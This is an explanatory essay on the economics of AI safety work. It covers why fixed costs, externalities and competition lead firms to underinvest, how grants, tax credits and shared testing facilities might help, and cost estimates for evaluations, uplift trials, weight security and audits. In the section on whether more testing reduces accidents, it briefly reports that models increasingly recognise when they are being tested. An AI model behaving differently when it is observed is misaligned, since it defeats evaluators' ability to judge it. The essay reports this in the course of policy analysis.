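# Public subsidies and shared infrastructure to lower firms' fixed costs of AI safety work

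## Safety work, fixed costs and the case for public help

Safety work is the research, testing, security, monitoring and auditing a firm does to make harm from its AI systems less likely or less severe. Much of this work costs about the same whether the firm has ten thousand users or a hundred million, and the firm has to pay for it before selling anything. Governments, and sometimes charities, can cover part of the cost through grants, tax credits, public testing facilities, shared tools or cheap computing power. Whether they should depends on why firms would do too little safety work without help. Economists have several quite different explanations, which support different remedies.

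### One company and its laboratory

An imaginary company of about two hundred people trains its own general-purpose language model, sells access to a few thousand businesses, and plans to release a stronger model in the spring. Its managers want to know whether the new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. To find out, they need an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The company has to decide whether to build its own team and laboratory to run one.

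Software can test any model cheaply with a set of questions and computer tasks, but testing how much a model helps people in a laboratory is expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with participants who had never worked in a biology lab. It was designed to measure how much AI help improved what they could do there, an improvement known as "uplift". The pilot was too small for statistically significant results, so a company that wanted a firm answer would have to pay for a larger study.

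These tests are also hard to design. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting them, draws on interviews with people who have run such tests. Asking volunteers to make a real pathogen would be unsafe, so designers need a harmless substitute task, and they will struggle to tell how good a proxy it is. Several lab techniques may achieve the same result, but a study may be able to equip participants for only one. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, calls human studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" and concludes that they cannot replace tests run directly on the model.

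The company would therefore have to pay for suitable lab space, equipment, a few specialists and months of design work. These are fixed costs, meaning they do not grow with the firm's sales or with how often people use its system. They take a larger share of revenue at smaller firms. For example, a hypothetical programme costing $10 million a year would take a fifth of revenue at a company with sales of $50 million, but a thousandth at one with sales of $10 billion.

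Some of that money is also sunk, meaning the company cannot get it back if it changes its mind. It could resell the freezers and sublet the room, but it could not recover the months of salary it paid biologists to work on a substitute task that turned out to be a poor proxy. This gives a cautious manager a reason to wait, especially if a public laboratory or somebody else's test suite might make the investment redundant within a year.

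Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, here usually a unit of safety effort, such as another participant in the bench study, another version of the model run through the question set, or another week of trying to break the safeguards. For an automated test suite, the marginal cost is small compared with the cost of writing the suite, but for the bench study it is not small, because each extra participant needs supervision and materials. Fixed cost mainly affects whether the company starts a programme at all, since it will want the expected gain to cover the outlay, while marginal cost affects how much testing it does once the programme exists.

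### Which safety work is fixed

The table sorts the main kinds of safety work by what drives their cost. The sorting is rough because almost every item also includes some of the other kind of cost.

| Safety work | Mostly fixed or mostly use-driven | What complicates the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Fixed | The firm may never get a usable result |
| Test suites | Fixed | They wear out and need replacing |
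| Secure facilities | Fixed | Larger models and more staff need more room |
| Specialist staff | Fixed | A firm cannot hire a tenth of a virologist |
| Monitoring of live use | Use-driven | It needs software and a minimum crew before the first alert |
| Incident response | Use-driven | Someone has to be on call even in a quiet month |

The cost of a test suite does not rise with the number of customers, but it recurs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe how benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) become "saturated" when so many models score near the top that the test no longer distinguishes them. A firm that frequently releases models therefore pays something like a fixed cost per generation. It must also choose the quality of its tests. According to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), existing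 evaluations tend to be either easy to create but static, or dynamic but resource-intensive, and most AI development teams have no dedicated safety expertise.

Monitoring, by contrast, continues for as long as the product is in use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that testing before release happens in episodes, while a released model keeps encountering new users and attackers. The paper also repeats a figure that 9% of small firms actively monitor their AI systems in use. This figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, small firms also neglect work whose cost is supposed to shrink with their size, perhaps because monitoring requires software and a minimum number of staff, or perhaps for reasons unrelated to cost.

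### Three reasons for doing too little

Firms have selfish reasons to do safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Such advice hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer chatbot or pay the model's supplier to make one. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors like this one, not catastrophes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly argues that competition already pushes firms to work on models that present invented facts as true, because whoever fixes the problem wins customers.

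In the pathogen case, by contrast, the people who would be hurt are mostly not the company's customers. Their losses are an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, so the firm does not count it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which impose psychological and social costs on the victim that never appear in the developer's accounts. They add that incentives weaken further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that the law has not settled who is liable for much of it. The two-hundred-person company might therefore see the laboratory as a poor investment even if it would prevent an enormous loss to strangers.

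Even a firm that took full account of the harm it could do to strangers would have too little incentive to do research, because its competitors can benefit without paying. If its biologists publish a much better way to measure uplift, for example, every competitor can use the method for free. This unpaid benefit to other firms is called a spillover. (It is strictly a beneficial externality, but it has a separate name here because it leads to a different policy.) Trout argues that AI safety research is especially exposed to this problem because it consists mostly of ideas and methods, which spread more easily than machines, and because exploratory research has to be paid for up front. These are the usual reasons for public research grants, which Trout calls essential for AI safety, although the article's main proposal is compulsory insurance and Trout works for an AI insurance company.

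The strength of the spillover argument for public money depends on what kind of safety research is missing. Trout concedes that much safety research consists of small improvements to established techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Firms have refined those techniques extensively on their own. Spillovers are a stronger reason to fund research into new methods with no foreseeable product, but Trout admits that nobody yet knows how much of that research will be necessary.

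In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe the general problem as free-riding, because each company bears the costs of its own safety measures and can benefit from everyone else's. They also distinguish safety knowledge, which one firm can use without leaving less for others, from computing power, research funding and specialist staff, which are limited. This distinction matters for designing subsidies.

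Spillovers can also run down the supply chain. When a developer makes its model safer, all the downstream firms, which build products on that model, gain. The developer recovers only as much of that gain as it can bargain for in fees. Tsoy's analysis suggests that the developer may therefore underinvest in safety, even if nobody outside the market is harmed.

Competition can also discourage safety work. If the company delays its spring release by two months to finish the bench study, a less careful competitor may take its customers. The engineers and processors it assigns to testing are also unavailable for making the model more capable. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off between speed and safety. It does not require selfish managers, since even managers who cared deeply about outsiders could reason that a delay would just give the market to a less careful company.

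Trout thinks the race most discourages work to prevent rare catastrophes at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Such work gives no reliable commercial advantage, while a start-up that misses its growth targets can lose its investors long before any disaster arrives. Money alone is a poor solution because a grant can pay for the laboratory but can't give the company back its two months. An existing laboratory with trained staff and a tested protocol might save the company that time.

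### When a fixed cost justifies public money

A high fixed cost is not in itself a market failure. Airlines buy aircraft and drug companies build factories, and the size of those costs alone doesn't justify public funding. If the bench study costs more than it is worth to everybody affected, the company is right to skip it. If ten companies want much the same study, the usual commercial solution is for a specialist to build one laboratory and sell its services to all ten, which avoids the waste of building ten. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes independent testing providers that already do this kind of work.

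The case for public help changes when a fixed cost is combined with an externality, a spillover or a race, because the company then pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. It cannot respond by building a slightly smaller laboratory, since a laboratory has a minimum workable size. The result is no programme at all, rather than a somewhat smaller one.

Lack of finance can do the same damage, even where the investment would pay for itself. A lender can repossess and sell a machine, but a half-finished test suite has little resale value. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* reports that, for a similar reason, the British government plans to pay small AI firms up front in a £100 million purchasing competition, because they often lack the turnover and cash reserves of larger rivals. One strand of the competition concerns managing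 the risks of AI agents. This argument is hard to extend to the largest developers. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, and a firm that size can fund a biology laboratory. Any case for subsidising it has to rest on one of the other grounds.

People easily confuse the fixed cost of safety work with the fixed cost of the product itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the report by Bengio and colleagues, warned that firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). Its example was early commercial aviation, where the cost of buying and maintaining aircraft left thin margins and some airlines cut corners. That fixed cost is mostly the cost of the product. For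 an AI company, the equivalent is the cost of training the model, which a subsidised test laboratory does not reduce. The same report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

### The instruments, and what to ask of them

Public help comes in five main forms:

- A grant is money that a public body or charity pays for a specified piece of safety work.
- A tax credit cuts the tax bill of a firm that has spent its own money, as in ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), where the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% credit for AI security research.
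- A public testing facility examines firms' models at public expense, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, for which the government planned a further £120 million in October 2026 according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- Shared tools are test suites, software and data that several firms use and none has to build alone, such as *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents that researchers built with outside funding and borrowed laboratory space.
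- Subsidised computing power gives firms or researchers processor time below the market price, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that the effect on total safety depends on who receives it.

Shared infrastructure means any facilities, tools, data or computing power that firms use in common, such as testing facilities.

Free time in a public biology laboratory would probably lower the two-hundred-person company's cost. A government grant to hire its own specialists might not lower it by much. If few biologists understand language models, and every subsidised firm is bidding for the same ones, part of the money goes to higher salaries.

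A subsidy's additionality is the safety work that would not have happened without it. If a company had already budgeted for a laboratory, free access saves it money and adds no testing. The company might even do less, by disbanding its own biology team because the government is now handling the problem. This is crowding out, a fall in a firm's own effort because someone else supplies or pays for the work. The ARI proposal tries to guard against paying for existing work by requiring firms to spend more than in the previous year. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that firms would also have to publish their findings, a condition aimed at spillovers. A facility can also go unused. The American tests of models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August 2026, are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’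 hacking powers*), so a company in a hurry can decline them.

More testing does not guarantee fewer accidents. Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluations before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the world, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Trout distinguishes care from activity, which for a driver are roughly how cautiously they drive and how many miles they cover. If a safety certificate helped the company sell its model to ten times as many businesses, total accidents could rise even if each use became safer. Testing also has to change a decision to reduce harm. If the bench study finds real danger, the company must add safeguards or postpone the spring release, and free laboratory time does not lower the cost of postponing.

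## How a fixed cost can stop a firm from investing in safety

If a safety laboratory costs the same however much a firm sells, it is a better investment for a firm that sells more. Competition can therefore discourage safety work by dividing the same customers among more firms, even when no firm is racing or careless.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a safety programme earns a firm a private gain of g for every dollar of sales. The gain might come from fewer refunds and lawsuits, or from customers who pay more for a product they trust. It excludes any benefit to third parties. If the firm sells q dollars a year and the programme costs a fixed F a year, the programme pays for itself only if gq is at least F.

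If n firms split a market worth S dollars a year equally, each sells S/n and invests only if gS/n is at least F. So they invest only if n is at most gS/F.

If S is $1 billion, g is 2% and F is $4 million, the programme is worth $20 million a year across the whole market, enough to cover five laboratories. With five firms, each sells $200 million, gains $4 million and just breaks even. If a sixth firm enters, each firm's sales fall to about $167 million and its gain to $3.3 million. A laboratory would then lose its owner about $670,000 a year, so none of the six firms runs one. The number of laboratories falls from five to none, although the technology and the danger have not changed.

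The five laboratories together cost $20 million, as much as they earned for their owners. If one laboratory could do the testing for all five firms, it would cost $4 million and save $16 million. Sharing also removes the limit on the number of firms. Six firms sharing the cost would each pay about $670,000 for a gain of $3.3 million, and ten firms would each pay $400,000 for a gain of $2 million.

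A private testing company could charge each of the six firms any fee between $670,000 and $3.3 million, so the firms would not need public money. Now suppose the programme also prevents three cents of harm to people outside the market per dollar of sales. The total benefit is then five cents per dollar, and separate laboratories are worth their cost with up to twelve firms in the market. With six to twelve firms, every firm goes without a laboratory that would be worth its cost to society even if firms could not share one.

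A grant of about $670,000 to each of six firms would be enough for all six to open laboratories, at a public cost of $4 million. The same money could instead pay for one shared laboratory in full. If there were only five firms, the grant would go to laboratories that already existed. If there were ten, each laboratory would lose $2 million a year without the grant, so the grant would be too small to change anything. A flat grant of this size adds safety work only at firms slightly too small to break even, here those with sales between $167 million and $200 million.

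Firms in real markets do not have equal shares, and whether each one invests depends on its own sales. If one firm sold $700 million and three others sold $100 million each, the large firm would invest and the small ones would not. Most customers would then use a tested product, even though most firms had done no testing. Market growth also helps, since a market twice the size can support ten laboratories.

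Current sales are also a poor guide to q for young AI companies. In 2025, Trout put the valuation of the AI developer xAI at $80 billion, roughly 800 times its last annual revenue, which implies revenue of about $100 million. A $4 million laboratory fails the test on those sales. But investors who pay 800 times revenue expect far larger sales, and a company with that backing can plan for them. If it skips the laboratory, the cost is probably not the reason.

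### Starting a programme and doing more of it

Suppose the first round of testing in the two-hundred-person company's bench study is worth $3 million to the company, the second $1.5 million, the third $750,000 and the fourth $375,000. Each round costs $500,000 in staff time and materials. The company would stop after three rounds, because the fourth costs more than it is worth. The three rounds are worth $5.25 million and cost $1.5 million, which leaves $3.75 million to set against the cost of the laboratory.

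If the laboratory costs $4 million, the company never starts. If a subsidy lowers the cost to $3 million, the company starts and runs three rounds. If the government provides the laboratory free, the company still runs three rounds, because a fourth would cost $500,000 and be worth only $375,000. Lowering a fixed cost changes whether a firm starts, but not how much it does afterwards, unless the marginal cost falls too.

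If a subsidy instead cuts the cost of a round to $300,000, the company runs four rounds and has about $4.4 million left over, enough to pay for the original $4 million laboratory. So a subsidy on marginal cost can get a programme started as well as enlarge it, but it costs more. In this example, the smallest grant that gets the company to start is $250,000, and the company then runs three rounds of testing. The subsidy on each round costs $800,000 in total, and the company runs four.

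The distinction is less sharp in practice. A company short of cash might use its savings on the laboratory to fund a fourth round that it could not otherwise finance. A public laboratory with trained supervisors lowers the cost of each round as well as the cost of the building. But a policy that only removes the entry cost should mainly lead more firms to start programmes, and there is little reason to expect firms that already had one to expand it.

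### A model with rivals

In a real market, the gain from safety depends partly on what competitors do, but the break-even condition takes it as given. The standard economic treatment of product safety avoided this complication by assuming that firms pay for safety on each unit, like a manufacturer that fits a guard to every saw. Each firm then chooses the guard that minimises the combined cost of the guard and expected injuries, and it makes the same choice whether it sells a thousand saws or a million. Daughety and Reinganum (2016) explain in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* that the number of competitors has no effect on safety in such a model, so competition authorities and courts can ignore each other.

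That no longer holds when the firm has to pay for safety up front. A car maker, for example, has to develop an airbag before it can sell any cars with one. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) therefore uses a model with two stages. In the first, each firm chooses its level of safety effort and pays t per unit. In the second, each firm sees the others' choices and decides how much to produce. Prices then adjust until everything sells.

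Customers in the model know the risks. If a product might hurt them and the courts would not fully compensate them, they reduce what they will pay by exactly the loss they expect to bear. The firm therefore pays for all the expected harm to its customers, partly in lawsuits and partly in lower prices. Daughety and Reinganum add this harm to the cost of production and call the sum the "full marginal cost" of a unit of output. More safety effort lowers this sum at first, because accidents become rarer or milder, but eventually raises it, because safer products cost more to make.

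In this model, safety effort is a fixed cost only in the sense that it does not grow with sales. The firm chooses how much effort to make, and t is the marginal cost of that effort. Because there is no minimum size of laboratory, effort shrinks gradually, whereas in the simple example it dropped suddenly. For the same reason, a subsidy that lowers t raises safety effort at every firm in the model, including firms that were already doing a lot.

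A firm with no competitors keeps adding safety effort until

units sold × saving per unit = t

where the saving is the fall in full marginal cost from one more unit of effort. For a firm with competitors, the condition becomes

units sold × saving per unit × (1 + b) = t

The extra term b is what Daughety and Reinganum call business stealing. A firm that makes its product safer will produce more of it. Its rivals expect this and produce less, which leaves more of the market to the safer firm and gives it an additional reward for safety.

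### More firms and closer substitutes

Both terms depend on the number of firms, n, and on how easily customers can replace one product with another. This substitutability, γ, ranges from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. At a given level of safety, each firm's output is proportional to 1/(2 + (n − 1)γ), and b equals (n − 1)γ²/[(2 − γ)(2 + (n − 1)γ)].

An additional firm increases the reward from business stealing, but b never exceeds 1, so business stealing can at most double the return on safety effort. Output per firm, however, keeps shrinking towards zero as more firms enter. As long as the products compete at all, the loss of output always outweighs the gain from business stealing, so more firms mean less safety effort per firm. Daughety and Reinganum give an intuition close to the break-even condition: a firm that expects to sell less has fewer units over which to earn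 back its safety investment.

As products become closer substitutes, the return on safety first falls and then rises. When products are poor substitutes, making them slightly more alike mostly reduces each firm's sales, so the return falls. When they are already good substitutes, a safer product takes a lot of business from its rivals, so the return rises again. The table below, made by putting numbers into Daughety and Reinganum's equations, shows what a firm earns from one more unit of safety effort, as a percentage of what a monopolist would earn at the same level of safety.

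| Number of firms | Unrelated products (γ = 0) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | Identical products (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 85 | 85 | 89 |
| 5 | 100 | 58 | 54 | 56 |
| 10 | 100 | 38 | 33 | 33 |

These figures are returns, not amounts of safety effort. How far effort falls depends on how quickly the benefits of more safety diminish. Adding competitors lowers the return in every column except the first, where unrelated products leave each firm a monopolist in its own market. The return recovers only slightly in the right-hand columns, and with ten firms the recovery is too small to show after rounding. Even strong business stealing never brings effort back to the monopolist's level.

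### Too little safety, or too much

A monopolist's level of safety may not be the right one. Daughety and Reinganum compare the market with a planner who can set safety levels but must leave production decisions to the firms. If only customers can get hurt, firms with very similar products spend too much on safety. A firm profits by taking a rival's customers, but society gains nothing from the switch. In their model, five firms begin to overspend when γ passes about 0.59 and ten firms when it passes about 0.42, while two firms never overspend. A safety subsidy would add to the waste in a market that already overspends.

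This depends on how the firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities, rivals respond to a safer product by cutting their prices, which reduces the reward for making it. Daughety and Reinganum think firms are then more likely to provide too little safety.

The case for overspending also depends on the victims being customers. When a product can seriously harm outsiders who do not get full compensation, the market always supplies too little safety, even if t is zero. A firm that gets its safety effort free will improve safety only until its own full marginal cost is as low as possible. Any further improvement would make the product more expensive to produce, for the benefit of people who neither buy it nor collect full damages. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a safeguard that costs nothing to develop but uses extra computing power on every query. So a government could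 pay the entire cost of safety effort and still need liability or regulation to get as much safety as it wanted.

More safety effort can increase total harm to outsiders, because safer products sell better. Daughety and Reinganum contrast two cases. In the first, a petrol station puts thicker walls on its underground tank, which protects the neighbours' water and hardly affects how much petrol drivers buy. In the second, a drug has common side effects that are unpleasant for the patient and a rare one that can lead the patient to harm someone else. If research fixes only the common side effects, many more people take the drug and total harm to others can rise. The same could happen with a language model that stops making embarrassing mistakes but remains just as useful to criminals.

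### Research that competitors can use

So far, each firm's safety effort has protected only its own product. Research with spillovers helps competitors too. (Daughety and Reinganum use the word "spillovers" for harm to outsiders, which is a different thing.)

Suppose the $4 million in the first example pays for a finding that every firm can use and that is worth $20 million to them jointly. With five firms, each would just break even if it paid for the research alone, but each would rather wait for another firm to pay. With six firms, each firm's share of the $20 million is less than $4 million, so none will pay, although the finding is worth five times what it costs.

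Spillovers also weaken business stealing, because a firm cannot win many customers with a safety improvement that its rivals will soon copy. Trout notes that the two effects work against each other. Business stealing was the only force that made competition good for safety in the earlier model, and it is weakest for the research that is easiest to share.

Trout cites Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 article on cooperative and non-cooperative research, part of a large literature on what happens when competitors do research together. As Trout summarises the problem, firms may do too much research because they want each other's customers, or too little because the results leak to competitors. Cooperation should increase research when a lot leaks, because partners who decide together count the benefit to both, but it can reduce research when little leaks, because partners no longer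 profit from beating each other.

This suggests that firms should pool the safety work that rivals would copy anyway, such as methods for measuring a danger, and compete on safety features that customers can see and will pay for. Moving those features into a joint programme might give firms an excuse to do less work on them. Pooling also requires someone to collect the money. Trout proposes that insurers fund some of the research, because an insurer that covers several rivals benefits whichever of them uses it.

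### The cost of training the model is a separate problem

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also attributes weak safety investment to high fixed costs, but to those of the business as a whole. It gives an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, compared with a few cents for answering a query. The developer with the best model can therefore serve a huge number of customers cheaply, which puts the company in second place at a serious disadvantage. Developers have a strong incentive to skip some tests if doing so might decide who comes first. Models of AI races, such as those in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), formalise such contests.

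Both arguments involve fixed costs and competition, but they have different implications for market concentration. Under the break-even condition, having one dominant seller is good for safety investment because that seller can spread the cost of a laboratory over the whole market's purchases. In the 2025 report's argument, the competition to become the dominant seller harms safety investment. The two arguments could both be true of the same industry at different times. A subsidy that lowers the cost of the laboratory makes it easier to break even, but it doesn't reduce the reward for finishing first.

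Thin profit margins are a third reason a firm may spend too little on safety. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on firms that might go bankrupt. Such firms may take more care than a financially secure firm would if the main threat is a big accident, but they take less if the main threat is poor profits, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout cites studies, including one on airlines, that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms in financial difficulty. Trout also says that these results fit several explanations, including ordinary shortage of cash. They are evidence that struggling firms cut safety, which could happen regardless of how many competitors they have or how much a laboratory costs.

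### Does competition lower safety in practice?

There is a serious argument that competition has the opposite effect in AI. Tsoy models several firms that buy access to one supplier's language model and then compete with each other. Each firm can collect extra safety data for its own version, at a cost that depends on the amount of data and not on sales, much like the safety effort in Daughety and Reinganum's model. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. This is again due to business stealing, because fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and help it win sales from rivals.

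This result does not show that firms spend enough on safety. They can spend more than would suit the industry's shareholders and still spend less than a monopolist would, and far too little once effects on people outside the industry are counted. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI model less useful. The result applies only to the downstream firms. The supplier may still spend too little on its own safety training, which is the closest thing to shared infrastructure in Tsoy's economic model.

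Competition over safety also requires customers who can tell which products are safer. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Florian Baumann and Tim Friehe in which neither customers nor rivals can observe how much a firm has invested. Firms in that model can't win customers from rivals by investing more in safety, and they invest too little. In another model they review, customers know only the average safety of the industry, so each firm's improvement mostly benefits its competitors' reputations. Trout thinks ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, thanks to public benchmarks and reviews, but that business customers have much more trouble assessing the risks of a large deployment. If so, published test results could both save firms money and let careful firms prove to customers that they are careful.

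The best evidence would come from an industry whose victims are mostly not its customers, so Trout looks at pollution. Stephen Farber and Robert Martin found in 1986 that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, such as treating wastewater and recycling toxic chemicals. The break-even condition would predict this result. Trout reports that a 2016 study by Daniel Simon and Jeffrey Prince contradicts it, and concludes that there are too few studies to be confident either way. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Farber and Martin's finding is about investment, while the later study's title refers to toxic releases, which a factory can reduce by producing less.

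The evidence for AI is even thinner. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the examples of safety research included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout reads this as a sign that firms particularly neglect catastrophic risks, which customers give them little reward for reducing. That is plausible, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, so it can't show whether firms neglect safety research because a laboratory costs too much, because rivals would copy the results, or because they are in a hurry.

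## What AI safety work costs and which part is fixed

The cost of AI safety work ranges from less than a dollar, for running one ready-made test on a cheap model, to tens of billions of dollars, for data centres that could keep out the best-equipped foreign spies. Most published prices between those extremes are estimates by researchers and policy groups, several of whom want companies to do more of the work they are pricing. The estimates are rough, but they show that a cost one firm could easily cover could ruin another.

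### Tests and the people who run them

Running a test that somebody else has written costs little. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the cost of three such tests at April 2025 prices. A set of difficult science questions cost about $81 on GPT-4.5, then an expensive OpenAI model, and about $1 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A set of hacking tasks cost $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. The hardest level of GAIA, which gives a model long tasks that require tools such as a web browser, cost $1,265 and $9 respectively.

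These are marginal costs, and they recur with every model. A developer that ran a hundred tests at $1,000 each on ten successive versions of a model would spend $1 million. A downstream firm could run all three tests on GPT-4.5 for about $1,540, but it would have more trouble working out which tests suited its product and what the scores meant.

A red team, a group of specialists who try to make a model do harm, costs more than a benchmark because it takes people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests saving money by running a cheap benchmark first and bringing in a red team only if the score suggests the model could be dangerous.

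The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, roughly estimates staff costs. It assumes that each new model would need five extra people for three months. Three would be operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be red-teamers or research scientists on about €425,000 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in a relevant Anthropic job advertisement. The team would cost about €362,500 per model.

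That cost recurs with each model but doesn't grow with the number of users. Good red-teamers may not want a three-month job, so a company may have to employ them all year and spend more than the estimate. Two of them cost about €850,000 a year. A company with four releases a year could keep them busy, but a company with one would pay for nine months it didn't need. That company could instead hire an outside testing firm, if it could find one with staff to spare.

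*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how developers, who cannot test continuously, test at intervals and set warning thresholds some way below the point at which a model becomes dangerous. A developer that saves money by testing less often needs a wider safety margin, so it may have to stop and add safeguards earlier.

### Trials with human participants

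A study can be very cheap if participants only need a screen. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $11,000 to $15,000 for 750 people to spend an hour each in an online discussion. The study is unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but its budget gives a lower bound on the cost of recruiting people and giving them access to a model.

Uplift trials take much more of each participant's time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background worked through written biology questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. All the tasks were done on computers, so the researchers did not need a laboratory.

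*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that did need one. The organisers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. They also trained them in biosafety, online and in person, and gave them a four-hour introduction to language models so that everyone started with similar knowledge. The cost of such a trial depends heavily on its length. A hypothetical hundred participants working 80 hours each at $25 an hour would cost $200,000 in wages, excluding the laboratory, supervisors and materials.

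A developer can reuse the laboratory and the protocol for the next model, but has to recruit and train a new group of participants each time. The trial accepted only people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques, and anyone who has completed it may no longer qualify. This trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A company could read its own results sooner, but it would still struggle to fit a full laboratory trial into every release.

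### Protecting the model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection against such theft, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions.

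Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". The estimate has no breakdown and probably includes a lot of spending on things other than security, since an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre already costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Nevo does not say how much more a secure data centre would cost than an ordinary one, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to protect its weights.

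Most of the difference, whatever its size, would be a fixed cost, because the same walls and tamper-resistant hardware can protect several models, however many customers use them. Some costs recur, because a secure site needs guards, vetted staff and regular break-in tests. Nevo proposes that government teams run these tests every quarter.

### Independent audits

In an audit, outsiders check whether a company's safety practices match its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, a small team works for a few weeks or months and relies mostly on what the company tells it, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and may repeat the company's tests, at a cost of $1 million or more. The top two levels require continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year.

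The paper gives these figures with "very high uncertainty". Those for the top two levels are especially speculative because the paper considers the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. It recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Some audit work recurs on a schedule, and some depends on how often the developer changes its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining matters that change slowly, such as how the company is run, once or twice a year, and holding extra reviews when the developer trains or releases something new. Automated monitoring would cover what changes daily. None of this work grows much with sales. The first audit may cost more than later ones because the auditors can reuse software and secure test environments, although they might spend the savings on more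 thorough testing.

An audit also takes up the time of the company's own staff. Auditors need interviews, technical help and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards. At a company with a small safety team, the people answering the auditors' questions may be the ones who should be testing the next model.

### The cost of complying with European law

The Future Society's estimate covers the extra work that a draft of the EU AI Act would have required from developers of general-purpose models. The estimate is based on the European Parliament's June 2023 version, the strictest then under negotiation, so its figures are not the cost of complying with the final Act.

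| Extra cost per model | Trained with 10²⁴ operations | Trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Total as a share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Investment in the larger model is about 33 times as high, but the compliance bill is only 1.7 times as high. These figures are weaker evidence that compliance is a fixed cost than they appear, because much of the pattern rests on The Future Society's assumptions. For example, it assumed that a tenfold increase in training computation would lengthen internal evaluation by a third. By its count in December 2023, nobody had yet trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, so it had no actual costs to check its estimates against.

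The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips and a year of staff costs, which came to €457 million for GPT-4, so complying would have added 0.22%. The same compliance bill, about €1 million, is nearly 3% of the $40 million that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives for training GPT-4. Either way, a company that could afford to train GPT-4 could afford to comply. The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, drew the same conclusion.

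### One bill at three companies

The table shows what each item would cost three imaginary companies as a share of annual sales: a frontier developer with sales of $20 billion a year, a mid-sized developer with $500 million, and a downstream firm with $2 million. It assumes a continuous audit costs $5 million.

| Item | Frontier developer | Mid-sized developer | Small downstream firm |
|---|---|---|---|
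| Three ready-made tests, $1,540 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.08% |
| Documentation and quality management, about $400,000 | 0.002% | 0.08% | 20% |
| Second-level audit, $1 million | 0.005% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Continuous audit, $5 million | 0.025% | 1% | 250% |

At the mid-sized developer, a $1 million audit would break even if it earned the company an amount equal to 0.2% of its sales. It could easily do so if large customers ask for audit reports before they buy. At the frontier developer, even the continuous audit would cost a negligible share of sales.

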